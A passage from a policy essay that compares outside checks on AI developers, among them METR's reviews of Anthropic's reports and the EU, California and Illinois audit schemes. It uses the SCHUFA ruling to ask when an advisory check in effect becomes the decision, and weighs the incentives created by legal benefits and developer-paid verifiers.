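Each review applies to the specific text reviewed. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the Opus 4.6 report separately. When it later reviewed Anthropic's section on the risks of automated research, METR (2026) promised a further update if changes in the public version materially affected its opinions.

The Opus 4.6 review could not have prevented the model's release, because the model had already been public for weeks. METR says it was more confident in its conclusion because those weeks had passed without major incidents. A reviewer working before the release would not have had this evidence, so the same conclusion would have been harder to support when it could still have affected the decision.

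METR also depends on companies to grant it access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had in earlier projects. Illinois auditors, by contrast, will have a legal right to the material they need.

| Scheme | Who checks | What they may see | Effect of a good finding | Effect of a bad finding |
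|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two trained people, who may work for the system's user | The match; the article lists no other evidence | The user may act on the match | The user may not act on the match |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | An auditor the developer chooses to hire | Whatever the developer agrees to show | A court may consider the audit, but the developer gets no immunity | Stops nothing |
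| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent auditor the developer must hire each year | Everything reasonably necessary | No permission and no legal protection | Stops nothing directly, but the attorney general may seek a penalty for a violation |
| METR's reviews | METR, by agreement with Anthropic | Whatever Anthropic agrees to share | Published agreement, with no legal effect | Stops nothing |

### When a score counts as the decision

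A check with no formal power can still determine the outcome if the person who makes the decision always follows its result. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar arrangement in SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about the data behind it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

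Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If SCHUFA had made no decision, Article 22 did not apply to it.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court worried that otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

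A human check of a proof can leave the same gap. Suppose a specialist reviews formal statements for a software company and marks every report "not an approval". The manager who approves releases can't read Lean, and releases every program that passes. When a program loses a customer's data, the manager refers the customer to the specialist, who points to the label. By analogy with SCHUFA, the label should not determine who is accountable. If the specialist's finding in practice determines whether a program is released, the specialist should have to explain it and respond to challenges, and needs as much protection from commercial pressure as an approver would.

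A perfect record of agreement doesn't prove that the manager relies on the specialist. A manager who released all 200 programs that passed may have tested each one for speed and security and found no reason to refuse. If a failed check blocked release, the ten programs that failed aren't evidence either way, because the manager had no choice about them. Better evidence would be what else the manager examined and whether the manager could realistically have refused. For now, OpenAI doesn't seem to rely on the mathematicians' advisory group in this way, since it rejected several of the group's recommendations.

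The analogy with SCHUFA has several limits. Article 22 protects people whose personal data a computer has processed, so it gives no rights to a company seeking approval for its software. It also applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Review by a person who really examines the evidence is the kind of safeguard the GDPR calls for, but signing without looking may not count. The judgment might therefore apply quite directly to a shop that bans customers based on facial matches that two guards always confirm at a glance, though the Court did not consider such a case.

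The judgment also didn't give SCHUFA the bank's authority. A good credit score doesn't entitle anyone to a loan. Similarly, a company that has released every program that passed its specialist's check doesn't have to release the next one that passes. The analogy supports giving the checker some of an approver's duties, but not treating the check as an approval.

### Whether verified developers should get legal benefits

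The argument for the legal benefits in SB 813's early drafts is that few developers will volunteer for an audit without them. Suppose, using invented figures, that an audit costs $2 million and a developer faces a 5% chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit, an expected loss of $10 million. A certificate that defeats the claim is worth up to $10 million, so the developer will want one. A presumption that halves the chance of losing is worth $5 million, still more than the audit costs. If the audit is only one fact among many and lowers the chance from 5% to 4.5%, it is worth $1 million, and the developer probably won't volunteer.

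A scheme can find faults only if developers use it. Developers who submit to a check may correct problems before anyone gets hurt, as Anthropic corrected its report for METR. A small company can also use a recognised standard to see what a court is likely to consider careful. Customers or insurers might demand audits even without a legal benefit, but a developer can't count on that when deciding whether to pay for one.

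Critics object that the developer chooses and pays the verifier. On the same figures, a developer loses a certificate worth $10 million if the verifier refuses to issue it, so strict verifiers would tend to lose clients to lenient ones. A ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one in SB 813, doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different verifier the next year. Boeing's employees came under undue pressure even though they were acting for the government when they made their findings. If a verifier passes an unsafe system, anyone the system injures bears the loss, despite having had no say in choosing the verifier.

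Legislators can also offer the benefit without requiring much of a check. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill's synopsis mentions no outside examination of either document. The protection would encourage developers to publish the documents but give them little reason to make them good.

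The objection is very strong against an affirmative defence, which would make a private verifier's mistake binding on the person it harmed. It is weaker against a presumption, because the claimant could still show that the check was poor. A law could reduce the problem further by having the state assign verifiers or by rewarding developers for publishing a full audit instead of for passing one. Developers would then gain less from a lenient verifier, and claimants could read any criticisms. SB 813 does a little of this by making an audit relevant whatever its result, but AB 1405 sends the report only to the developer.

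Illinois's audits are compulsory, so the state doesn't need to attract developers to them. But developers will still choose and pay their auditors, and an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to please the client even when passing brings no legal benefit.
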